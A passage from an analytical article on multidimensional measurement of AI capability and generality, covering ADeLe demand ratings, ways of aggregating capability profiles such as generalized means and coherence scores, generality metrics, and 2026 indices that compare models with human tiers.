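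When GPT-4o disagreed strongly with the human raters, it tended to rate too high. It gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for applied-science knowledge, while the human raters gave it a 0, presumably because it is ordinary biology. Zhou and colleagues report no case in which GPT-4o rated two or more levels below the human raters. This error would make every model look more capable than it is, because some of the questions rated at high levels would be easy.

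### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure how much natural science a model knows, Zhou and colleagues first discard every question that demands more of something else than of natural science knowledge, which leaves 3,785 questions. They then plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve, which falls as the questions get harder. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has an ability of 4.3.

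A measure of ability should not depend on the mix of questions, but an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its average would drop below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, so the curve would still cross 50% at 4.3. The calculation also uses only one model's answers, so adding other models doesn't change the result, though it can in factor analysis or on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

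However, discarding questions doesn't fully isolate an ability, because ties are allowed. A question at level 4 for both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both curves, and a wrong answer lowers both even if the model lacked only one. Ties are probably common. Across the 16,108 questions, the demand for forming new concepts correlates strongly with those for logic and metacognition, although most demands correlate only weakly or moderately.

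The scale is weaker still at the top. If a strong model answers more than half of the level-5 questions correctly, its curve doesn't cross 50% within the data. Zhou and colleagues force every curve down by adding an artificial data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and giving it half of the total weight in the fit. Any ability score above 5 in the published profiles therefore depends partly on this assumption.

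### Comparing a profile with two questions

Here is an invented model alongside the real ratings of two questions, on four of the 18 scales:

| Scale | Model's ability | Population question | Question about the 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Applied-science knowledge | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Natural-science knowledge | 4 | 0 | 4 |

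The model should get the population question right, since each of its abilities is at least three levels above the demand. It will probably fail the medical question because its applied-science knowledge is two levels too low.

Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for turning such a comparison into a number. For each scale, they use the curve from item response theory with a slope of 1, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand))). For the medical question, the four results are 0.73, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.5. One way to combine them is the geometric mean (multiply the four numbers and take the fourth root), which gives 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.96 for the population question. The full version uses all 18 scales and a term for guessing. If the model's applied-science ability were 5 instead of 3, its result on the medical question would rise to 0.63.

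A geometric mean lets good logic partly make up for missing medical knowledge. But if the question depends on a medical fact the model doesn't have, logic won't help, and the lowest of the four numbers, 0.12, is a better estimate than 0.44.

### How well the ratings predict success

To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model, a method that pools the results of many decision trees. Each forest learned from data how the demands combine, and used a question's 19 numbers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

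The main measure of how well the predictor works is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. For GPT-4o's answers, the predictor scored 0.882 on new questions from tasks it had seen in training and 0.851 on tasks it had not seen.

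The AUROC differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that come true. The ADeLe Team's summary for Microsoft gives "approximately 88% accuracy" for models like GPT-4o, but that figure seems to be the AUROC. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

The table compares the demand ratings with other ways of predicting success. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

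| What the predictor uses | New questions, seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand numbers | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| the question's text, read by a Llama model trained for the purpose | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| a numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4o's answer to "how difficult is this, from 1 to 5?" | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

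On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings does no better than the specially trained Llama model, although it trains in 4 seconds on a laptop and the Llama model takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. Those 4 seconds don't include the work of rating the questions, which researchers have to do only once. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings-based predictor is clearly better. It is also well calibrated on familiar tasks, which means that when it gives a group of questions a 70% chance of success, the model being tested gets about 70% of them right.

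In the last row of the table, a single difficulty rating scores 0.699 on unseen benchmarks. Its improvement over guessing is about four fifths of what all 19 numbers achieve. The extra dimensions help least when a task is unlike anything the predictor has seen, which is the situation that matters most for deployment. We would expect roughly this result if a strong general factor accounts for most of the differences in how models perform.

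Predictions are also less accurate for the models most like today's. For the reasoning model o1, the AUROC drops from 0.853 on seen tasks to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it only drops to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's drop to a lack of questions hard enough to make it fail. They propose a second rubric that divides the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+. Without it, the 2026 models would probably be even harder to predict than o1.

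GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions, with an AUROC of 0.876 on seen tasks. Its predictability therefore doesn't seem to depend on having rated the questions itself. Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate the risk of a bad answer before a model responds.

### What benchmarks really test

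The ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does, even before any model is tested on it. A benchmark may cover too narrow a range of levels of the ability it is named for to separate good models from better ones, or it may require a lot of other abilities.

For example, a benchmark based on a civil service exam is described as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its questions also make considerable demands on almost every other ability. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, have a different fault, which is that nearly all their questions are at similar levels of demand.

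The ADeLe Team have since given 14 benchmarks a validity score. Each score matches the number of abilities that the benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, as a share of all those it either claims or turns out to measure. The highest score is 40%, for a set of university science problems called SciBench. MMLU-Pro gets 17%, and nine of the 14 get zero, including those based on the SAT and LSAT admission tests. A benchmark can get zero and still test abilities it claims to test, because the standard requires questions across the whole range of levels. For example, a test can depend heavily on logic without including very easy and very hard logic problems.

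The same ratings help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, is mostly at levels 2 and 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning. USA Mathematical Olympiad problems from 2025, on which models did badly, are at levels 4 and 5. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models got 61.8% on the easy half of a benchmark called OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the typical reasoning demand from around level 3 to level 4, where that model's curve is steepest. They add that the drop may be less than 10 points for much weaker or much stronger models. Researchers who saw only one of the two scores could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

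RIMO has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that asks for proofs. The two sets have similar ratings for reasoning, but the proofs demand much more skill at expressing ideas in words. These ratings count against RIMO's own explanation that models did worse on the proofs because they lack mathematical reasoning.

### How 15 models differ

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta's Llama 3 series and DeepSeek. The newest date from 2024 and early 2025, so their profiles no longer describe current models. They are still worth studying because the set includes models of many sizes, with and without reasoning training. Overall scores ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, a small model without instruction tuning, to 84% for o1.

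Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning training helped more with logic and mathematics. DeepSeek's four entries are small models trained to imitate the step-by-step answers of its large R1 model. They did well at these skills for their size but scored lower on knowledge. The one with 32 billion parameters got 75% of all the questions right, against 68% for a Llama model more than twelve times as large. The two were also trained on different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but o1 shows a similar advantage over OpenAI's earlier models.

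Increasing model size also brought diminishing gains. Llama's score rose from 22% to 38% between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but only from 65% to 68% between 90 and 405 billion. A percentage score can level off just because the test has too few hard questions, but the ability scales, which have no 100% ceiling, level off too.

Surprisingly, the reasoning models were also better at modeling other minds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that thinking step by step helps a model separate what is true from what a character believes, but they urge caution because only about 300 questions went into that scale. Another reason for doubt is that both the people and GPT-4o gave the top rating for modeling minds to a question that can be answered by deduction. It describes a celebrity whose denials and silence both help gossip spread, and asks which of four statements must be true. If many of the 300 questions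 are like this one, the reasoning models may only have been better at logic.

The questions are also all text with fixed answers, which leaves out most of what people do together and anything that takes place over time. ADeLe has no scale for long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero in *A Definition of AGI*. Rating tasks can reveal an ability that every model lacks, but only if an expert thought of that ability and someone collected tasks that need it.

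### Does good prediction make the dimensions real?

The ADeLe Team compare their list with the OECD's and write that "the initial choice is not that relevant provided you build predictive models". Researchers can start from almost any list, test how well it predicts success, and keep the dimensions that improve the predictions.

Their own results support this only in part. On unseen benchmarks, the predictor scored 0.582 with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use, and 0.558 with a set of six categories for what people ask language models to do. Both scores are well below that of the single rating of difficulty, so a list can be too crude to be a useful starting point. But once a list is detailed enough, its exact contents seem to matter little. With only the six most useful of the 19 numbers, the predictor scored 0.742 on unseen benchmarks, against 0.747 with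 all of them. The six had an advantage because the team chose them by their importance in the same data.

If the choice of dimensions hardly matters, good prediction can't show that a particular list is the right one. A rectangle's length and width determine its perimeter and area, and vice versa, so either pair can predict equally well whether it will fit through a slot. Similarly, "logic" and "picking out relevant information" might be two separate abilities or two overlapping descriptions of one, and a predictor that uses both ratings would do well either way.

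Prediction is better at exposing dimensions that contribute nothing. On questions that mainly demand spatial reasoning, models did no worse as the demand rose, and the rating for modeling other minds contributed less to the predictions than any other rating. Zhou and colleagues keep both scales because current benchmarks hardly test them. This is reasonable, but the case for these two scales still rests on theory. The most useful ratings also vary between model families. Spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science are among the top five for DeepSeek's models but not for Llama's, so a list trimmed to suit one family could fail for another.

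Two dimensions are more likely to be separate if changing a model affects one more than the other. Increasing model size mainly raised knowledge, while reasoning training mainly raised logic, which would be hard to explain if the two were a single ability. ADeLe's data support this division between knowledge and logic much better than they support 18 separate abilities. Logic, picking out relevant information and modeling other minds improved together, so results from the 15 models can't establish whether these are three abilities or one. A developer could find out more by training a model only on stories about what people believe and want, then checking whether its logic curve also moves.

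## How can "more general" be measured when there are many dimensions?

If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it is more general. Otherwise, comparing the two requires a rule for turning each profile of ten or eighteen scores into a single verdict. These rules differ mainly in how much strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That choice is separate from the choice of weights, so people who weight every dimension equally can still rank the same systems differently.

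### From the mean to the minimum

Most of the rules belong to one family, the generalized mean:

G(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores on n dimensions, and the exponent p sets how far strengths make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the nth root). At −1 it is the harmonic mean (n divided by the sum of 1/s), and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. These are the results for the three hypothetical systems from the earlier example, scored on reasoning, knowledge and memory:

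| Rule | A (9, 1, 1) | B (7, 8, 2) | C (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, p = 1 | 3.67 | **5.67** | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean, p = 0 | 2.08 | 4.82 | **5.0** |
| Harmonic mean, p = −1 | 1.42 | 3.91 | **5.0** |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | **5** |

C scores 5 on every dimension, so its overall score is 5 under every rule. B has the highest arithmetic mean, but C overtakes B when p is below about 0.2.

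Choosing any of these rules means assuming something about how much an improvement counts. With the arithmetic mean, one more point counts the same on any dimension. With the geometric mean, doubling a score counts the same on any dimension, so raising B's memory from 2 to 4 would help as much as doubling its knowledge score. With the minimum, B could get full marks for reasoning and knowledge and still score 2 overall.

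Ranking systems by geometric mean gives the same order whatever units each dimension uses, because changing a dimension's units multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor. In the earlier example, such a change reversed the ranking. But the geometric mean needs a true zero on every scale, which is hard to establish for something like social cognition.

Another option is to set a pass mark on every dimension, such as the human median on each of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues describe. This doesn't require deciding how many points of memory equal a point of reasoning. But the result can depend heavily on where the marks are set. With a pass mark of 5, C is the only system that passes on every dimension, but with a pass mark of 6, C passes on none and B passes on two of the three.

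### Rescoring GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* uses the arithmetic mean, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage costs it only ten points out of 100. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general on this measure while lacking an essential faculty altogether. The proposed alternative calculates the generalized mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

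Coherence score = ½ ∫ G(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This reduces GPT-5 from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%, without changing how anyone tested them. (Fourati starts from 58% instead of the published 57%, which fits a working memory score of 50% instead of 40%.) The last column below applies the same formulas to a version of GPT-5 with some long-term memory:

| Exponent | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0 to 30% |
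|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| 0 | 16% | 55% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 53% |
| −1 | 0% | 50% |
| **Coherence score** | **24%** | **about 55%** |

The improvement in one domain adds 3 points to the mean and about 31 to the coherence score. GPT-5's coherence score is therefore low almost entirely because of a single zero, not general unevenness. A single zero also sharply lowers the score of a much stronger system. With full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth, a system would have a mean of 90% but a coherence score of about 38%, lower than that of a system that scored 40% in every domain.

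A zero also causes a mathematical problem, because it makes the geometric mean exactly zero and makes the formula divide by zero when the exponent is negative. Fourati replaces each zero with 10⁻⁶ and interprets this as the smallest competence a test could detect. The size of this number affects the result more than it should. The 16% in the table assumes a floor of one millionth of full marks. On the printed formula's scale of 0 to 100, 10⁻⁶ is a hundred-millionth of full marks, and the result would be about 10%. With a floor of 1%, which is closer to what a real test could detect, the geometric mean is 39% and the coherence score is about 36%.

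### Does a low coherence score mean a lack of coherence?

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, as when reasoning requires working memory, and that the weakest part often limits what a complex system can do. Both claims are plausible, but the formula doesn't account for which abilities depend on which. If GPT-5 had full marks for memory storage and a zero for mathematics, its coherence score would be the same. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and 70% for reasoning despite having no long-term storage, so at least on those tests the missing memory didn't hinder it much. The dependence may appear in longer work, but showing that would require tests of longer work.

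The paper also points out that the coherence scores are close to results on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is near the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is near its 6% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. In the same paper, GPT-5.1 scores 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 but 88.1% on a test of graduate-level science, so it's easy to find a test that matches almost any number.

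The score also depends on how finely a framework divides abilities. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each of the ten domains, using the published scores for their parts. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it scored zero on adapting to unstated rules. Its hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. Another interpretation is that strict rules give lower scores whenever someone splits a domain, since a narrower category is more likely to score zero. Such rules could also give low scores to many well-educated people who can't keep a beat.

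Merging domains has the opposite effect. Combining the three memory domains raises GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 58%, because the zero is averaged with higher scores. The same merger raised its mean by 8 points in the earlier regrouping.

The rule gives milder results when no score is close to zero. Fourati also applied it to four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence score, 67%, only about 5 points below its mean. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%) but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%). GPT-5.1's worst results were 3.5% on locating items on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2%, and 1% on a set of very hard math contest problems.

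GPT-5.1 scored 94% on another mathematics contest, so that 1% doesn't show that it lacked mathematical ability. A score near zero can mean that a system lacks an ability or that the test is very hard, and none of the rules so far distinguishes between the two.

### Generality as solving the easy tasks first

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) includes difficulty in its definition of generality. By this definition, a system is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so an assistant that can do all simple tasks but nothing harder is general without being very capable.

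Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Their definitions are:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √[2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ²]

Generality: 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread measures how far the curve departs from a sharp step, with complete success below some difficulty and complete failure above it. Here are five invented systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

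| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to nothing at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| fails everything up to 5, solves everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| solves everything up to 10 | 10 | 0 | infinite |

If the test has the same number of tasks at each difficulty, the first four systems get the same average score. But the first is the only one for which success on a task guarantees success on every easier task. Of any two fully general systems, the more capable one solves everything the other does, so a single score would be enough to rank them.

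This measure applies to one system at a time, unlike a general factor, which describes a population. In one experiment, 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some people were very general by this measure. About 13% were the opposite of general and tended to do worse on the easier mazes.

Another experiment compared how well 48 people and 12 programs could continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed those patterns and failed easy ones that didn't. But on a different test, of simple learning by trial and error, the machines were more general than people of similar capability.

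Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also asked whether greater capability comes with less generality. They rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1 and measured its correlation with capability in 13 analyses covering people, animals and machines. The correlation was clearly negative in only one, at −0.32, so they found little sign that more capable systems have to be more specialized. The highest correlation, 0.92, came from an object recognition experiment, and they acknowledge that the experiment's design may have produced much of it.

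The main weakness is that someone has to choose a measure of difficulty. The one negative correlation, from 419 programs that classify iris flowers, appeared when the researchers rated a flower as difficult if the most similar flowers belonged to other species. When they instead measured difficulty by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to classify a flower, the correlation for the same programs rose to 0.11, and the most capable program became a much simpler statistical method rather than a neural network.

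A low score for generality could therefore mean that a system is specialized or that the difficulty scale is wrong for it. ADeLe's demand levels could provide a difficulty scale for language models, but ADeLe has 18 such scales, so we would get up to 18 generality scores and need a rule for combining them.

### Breadth and reliability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to replace intelligence with generality as the thing that AI tests should measure. They first define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is a weighted mean:

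Generality = Σ Q(t) · f(t), summed over every task t

Q(t) is the probability that task t comes up, and f(t) is the model's performance on it. The definition doesn't assume a fixed list of important tasks or a hidden quantity called intelligence. In the accompanying example, an engineer designs a robot for handball and badminton and then finds that it can't play polo. Designing for the whole range of sports would avoid this problem without requiring a theory of "athletic intelligence".

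They also argue that testing a model on n independent tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would give a tenth of the error of one. But this assumes the tasks are drawn at random from Q. Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that are easy to collect and grade, which biases the estimate, and adding more of those tasks won't correct it. Q is also a set of weights, so the objection that every weighting is arbitrary applies here too. That objection is weaker when a company knows what its own staff ask a model to do.

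Dhar and colleagues then point out that a mean isn't enough, because one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. To separate them, they add a measure of spread that they credit to the 2021 paper:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model solves

This formula is different, and it gives strange results. In the table above, the system that solves only the easy half and the one that solves only the hard half would both have a spread of 3.2, so they would count as equally general. The system that solves everything would have a spread of 9.1 and count as the *least* general of the five. There is good reason to look at more than the mean, but the 2021 formula is a better way to do it.

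The case for generality is mostly practical. Dhar and colleagues argue that even good specialized systems aren't enough, because they are brittle and tasks change over time. That is a reasonable argument for a general office assistant, but it's less convincing for AlphaFold, since predicting a protein's shape is a task that changes very little.

### Generality as volume

Another flaw in adding up benchmark scores is that five similar tests count five times. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, try to correct this by giving each test a position in space. A test's distance from the origin represents its complexity, which they estimate from how large a neural network must be to reach each level of performance. The distance between two tests represents their dissimilarity, which they estimate by training networks on mixtures of the two tests and measuring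 how far performance departs from a simple average of the two.

A system's score on each test, from 0 to 1, then scales the distance of that test's point from the origin. The system's AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the resulting points and the origin. Adding a near-copy of an existing test hardly changes this volume.

Suppose two equally complex tests are so different that they lie at right angles, each at a distance of 1 from the origin. Full marks on both give a triangle with an area of 0.5. A system that scores 50% on each test gets an area of 0.125, while one that scores 90% and 10% gets 0.045, although both have the same mean score. When all the tests are at right angles, the volume is proportional to the product of the scores, so ranking systems by volume gives the same order as ranking them by geometric mean. A zero on any test makes both measures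 zero. With ten such tests, a system that scored 50% on each would get about a thousandth of the maximum volume.

Pereyda and Holder tested AIQ on small neural networks that had to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with 16 variations such as a heavier cart or a gust of wind. Single-layer networks had fair average scores but an AIQ close to zero. Otherwise, the groups of networks ranked in the same order by AIQ as by average score. In a comparison of five systems on three of the variations, the system with the lowest average score did not rank last by AIQ.

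The paper leaves large models to future work, and it isn't clear that its method would work for them. It bases the distances between tasks on how small networks learn, and those distances might be quite different for a language model. Calculating the volume would also take a lot of computation with many dimensions.

### When does a gap stop the work?

The right rule depends on how the work combines abilities. Compare a system that scores 100% on four abilities and 0% on a fifth with one that scores 75% on all five. Treat each score as the chance of success whenever the ability comes up:

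| Kind of work | 100% on four abilities, 0% on the fifth | 75% on all five |
|---|---|---|
| separate errands, each using one ability, in equal numbers | 80% completed | 75% completed |
| projects that need all five abilities | 0% completed | 24% completed |

The arithmetic mean is right for the errands. An office that sends an AI system hundreds of unrelated requests for translations, summaries and short programs gets full value from each success, and a failure at one doesn't spoil the others. For the projects, the chance of success is the product of the five scores, so a single missing ability stops the work, and the geometric mean ranks systems correctly. The minimum is a good rough guide when one ability is much weaker than the rest, but it ignores how small risks add up. If a project has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

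Researchers could therefore estimate the exponent for a given kind of work instead of picking one in advance. They would need profiles of many systems and a record of how often each system completed real jobs. ADeLe's predictors do something similar for single test questions by learning how the demands combine. None of the papers discussed here does this for whole jobs, and Fourati leaves using real dependencies between abilities to future research.

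The opposing view is that tools or people can make up for an ability the system lacks. Someone with a poor memory can keep a diary, and a company can have an employee make the phone calls while software does the paperwork. The missing ability then adds time and expense but doesn't reduce the result to zero, so the minimum and the geometric mean both penalize it too heavily. Even *A Definition of AGI* partly accepts this. One reason it tests narrow abilities separately is that a system might get through broader tasks by "compensatory strategies", which a customer would want it to use.

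This works only if doing what the system can't takes less work than getting the whole job done some other way. An employee can easily make two calls a day for an AI system. It's much harder to remind the system all day of what it learned last month, or to check every answer because any of them might be made up.

The disagreement over whether saved notes count as memory also matters much more under a strict rule. If notes let GPT-5 pass 30% of the long-term memory storage tests, counting them would add 3 points to its mean and about 31 to its coherence score.

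## Where do the foundation models of 2026 sit?

The best foundation models of late 2026 beat experts on many tests of scientific knowledge, solve research-level mathematics problems and finish some tasks that would take a person a week. They are weaker at work that calls for judgment. There is little evidence on whether they can keep learning after release or handle physical objects. Two studies from late summer 2026 place models on several dimensions at once, but autumn test results have already made parts of both out of date.

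### People and models on the same four axes

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an index that extends Epoch AI's single scale to four dimensions and adds human test-takers. The lab dropped the single scale because no single ability score can fit both people's results and models' results. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1 but do no better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

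The index uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives every test-taker several abilities instead of one. In simplified notation, the expected score on a benchmark is:

Expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities. The four a's, called loadings, set how much each ability counts on that benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is b, and g is the score from pure guessing.

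Suppose a person has an ability of 2 in puzzles and 0 in science, and a model has the reverse. A puzzle benchmark has a loading of 2 on puzzles and 0.2 on science, a difficulty of 2 and no credit for guessing. The formula gives the person 88% and the model 17%. On a four-option science test with the same difficulty and the two loadings swapped, the person gets 38% and the model 91%.

Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strength can make up for a weakness. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation never converged. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are weak evidence about how real tasks combine abilities, because the index uses each benchmark's average score, which hides the results on individual questions.

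The human test-takers are grouped into nine tiers: average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts, three tiers of committees (one drawn from each of those groups), top performers, and two levels of high-school mathematics and science student. The analysis treats each tier as one more test-taker and estimates a range of plausible values for every ability.

The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

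| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models against the human tiers, end of August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (simple physics in pictures) | probably above average humans, near skilled generalists, below experts | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (biology and chemistry relevant to weapons) | above all nine tiers | already crossed |
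| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | just reaching skilled generalists | committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | below people, but only because nobody ran these tests on current models | none |

The science result is less impressive than it looks. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scored 81%, while people with a PhD in the field scored 43%. The gap was narrower on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, at 95% against 81%. Chemists specialize, but the chemistry questions cover the whole field, which favors a test-taker with a very broad memory. The index also places every model since 2023 above every human tier on this axis, though nobody thinks the chatbots of 2023 were better scientists than a committee of experts. The researchers take this ranking as a sign that the benchmarks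 reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, which seems right.

### How firm are the crossing dates?

To project dates, the researchers took each plausible set of abilities from their analysis and tracked the highest ability any model had reached so far. They extended that record at its rate of growth over an 18-month window and noted when it reached each human tier. Repeating this for every plausible set gave ranges of dates. The table shows the middle of each range, but the 95% ranges extend years later, in some cases to 2035.

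These ranges assume that the axes and the human tiers are roughly in the right place, and the data alone don't settle that. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six per test-taker on average. Without further assumptions, different runs of the analysis found two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. One is a fixed rule that an expert is at least as good as a generalist, and a committee at least as good as one of its members, on *every* axis. The other is a mild preference for placing each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, above its predecessor. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes, though runs with only three axes still disagreed.

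The rule about people is reasonable for most tests, but it assumes that a specialist is never worse than a generalist at anything. The second assumption, that new models improve, matters more for the forecasts. If a new model has few scores, its estimated ability depends partly on this assumption, and the forecast then extends the assumed improvement.

Four of the ten runs also placed the human tiers lower on the agentic axis, by 2.71 units on average. On a benchmark with a loading of 1, that is the difference between scoring 50% and scoring 94%. In those four runs, models will soon have passed every human tier at agentic work but haven't yet reached the average human in fluid intelligence. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the other six are the headline result because they are the majority, not because evidence about people favors them.

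The agentic axis is the most exposed to this problem because so few people have taken its tests. The index's list of human scores has none for GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Bench Pro, the three benchmarks that define the axis. Human scores exist elsewhere, but they rest on limited evidence. The skilled generalist's 40% on a set of hard mathematics problems comes from one computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the average human's 99.9% on VPCT comes from three volunteers. For two professional benchmarks, in finance and law, the human "score" is how often experts agreed with each other.

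Four axes still predict scores left out of the analysis much better than one does. Part of that advantage may come from including human scores, which a single axis fits badly, so the result doesn't show that describing models alone takes four axes.

The fluid-intelligence forecast already looks doubtful. By November 17, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The index's average human scored 77% and 60%, and its skilled generalists, all science and technology graduates, scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. The best models have caught up with every human group on these two tests, except perhaps the committees. They could still remain behind on the fluid-intelligence axis for a long time, because its S-shaped curve magnifies small differences near the top. A panel of people scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-2,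 about four points above GPT-6.2, and on the curve that gap is about as large as the one between 50% and 98%. The researchers suggest giving benchmarks a ceiling below 100%, which would reduce this effect.

### A profile for the workplace

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) measures AI systems and jobs on the same list of abilities, because an employer can't tell from a benchmark average which tasks to hand over to an AI system. The paper uses the high jump as an analogy. We can predict how an athlete will do at a three-meter bar if we know they can clear two meters, but not if we only know that they cleared 85% of all their attempts.

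Prunty and colleagues followed ADeLe's method of rating questions by what they demand, but used their own list of 18 abilities chosen for ordinary work. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated questions from 22 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5 for each ability. The two raters hardly agreed on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped them. One was attention and impulse control, and the other was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. Both would matter to an employer, and they are missing from the profile only because the study failed to measure them.

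The remaining 16 abilities often occurred together, because a hard question tends to be hard in several ways. Prunty and colleagues merged abilities with similar ratings, which left eight dimensions and 19,535 questions.

They then estimated each system's level on each dimension from the questions it got right and wrong. For every ability that a question requires, the system has a margin, its level minus the question's demand. A rule combines the margins into a chance of success. Suppose a question needs three abilities and a system's margins are +3, +1 and −2. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the average margin of 0.67 would give a 66% chance of success. If only the weakest ability counted, the chance would be 12%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise called a soft minimum:

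Combined margin = −ln[(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + … + e^(−mₙ)) / n]

In the example this gives −0.96, or a 28% chance. (The full model also adds a constant, which is zero here.) They picked this version by inventing 20 systems with known abilities, simulating their answers and checking how well the analysis recovered the abilities. It recovered them well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between true and estimated levels. But the invented systems followed the rule that the analysis assumed, so, as the paper acknowledges, this test can't show that real systems follow it.

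The six real systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. Several are small, cheap models, and none belongs to the autumn's leading group. These are their average levels:

| Dimension | Average level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59% |
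| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56% |
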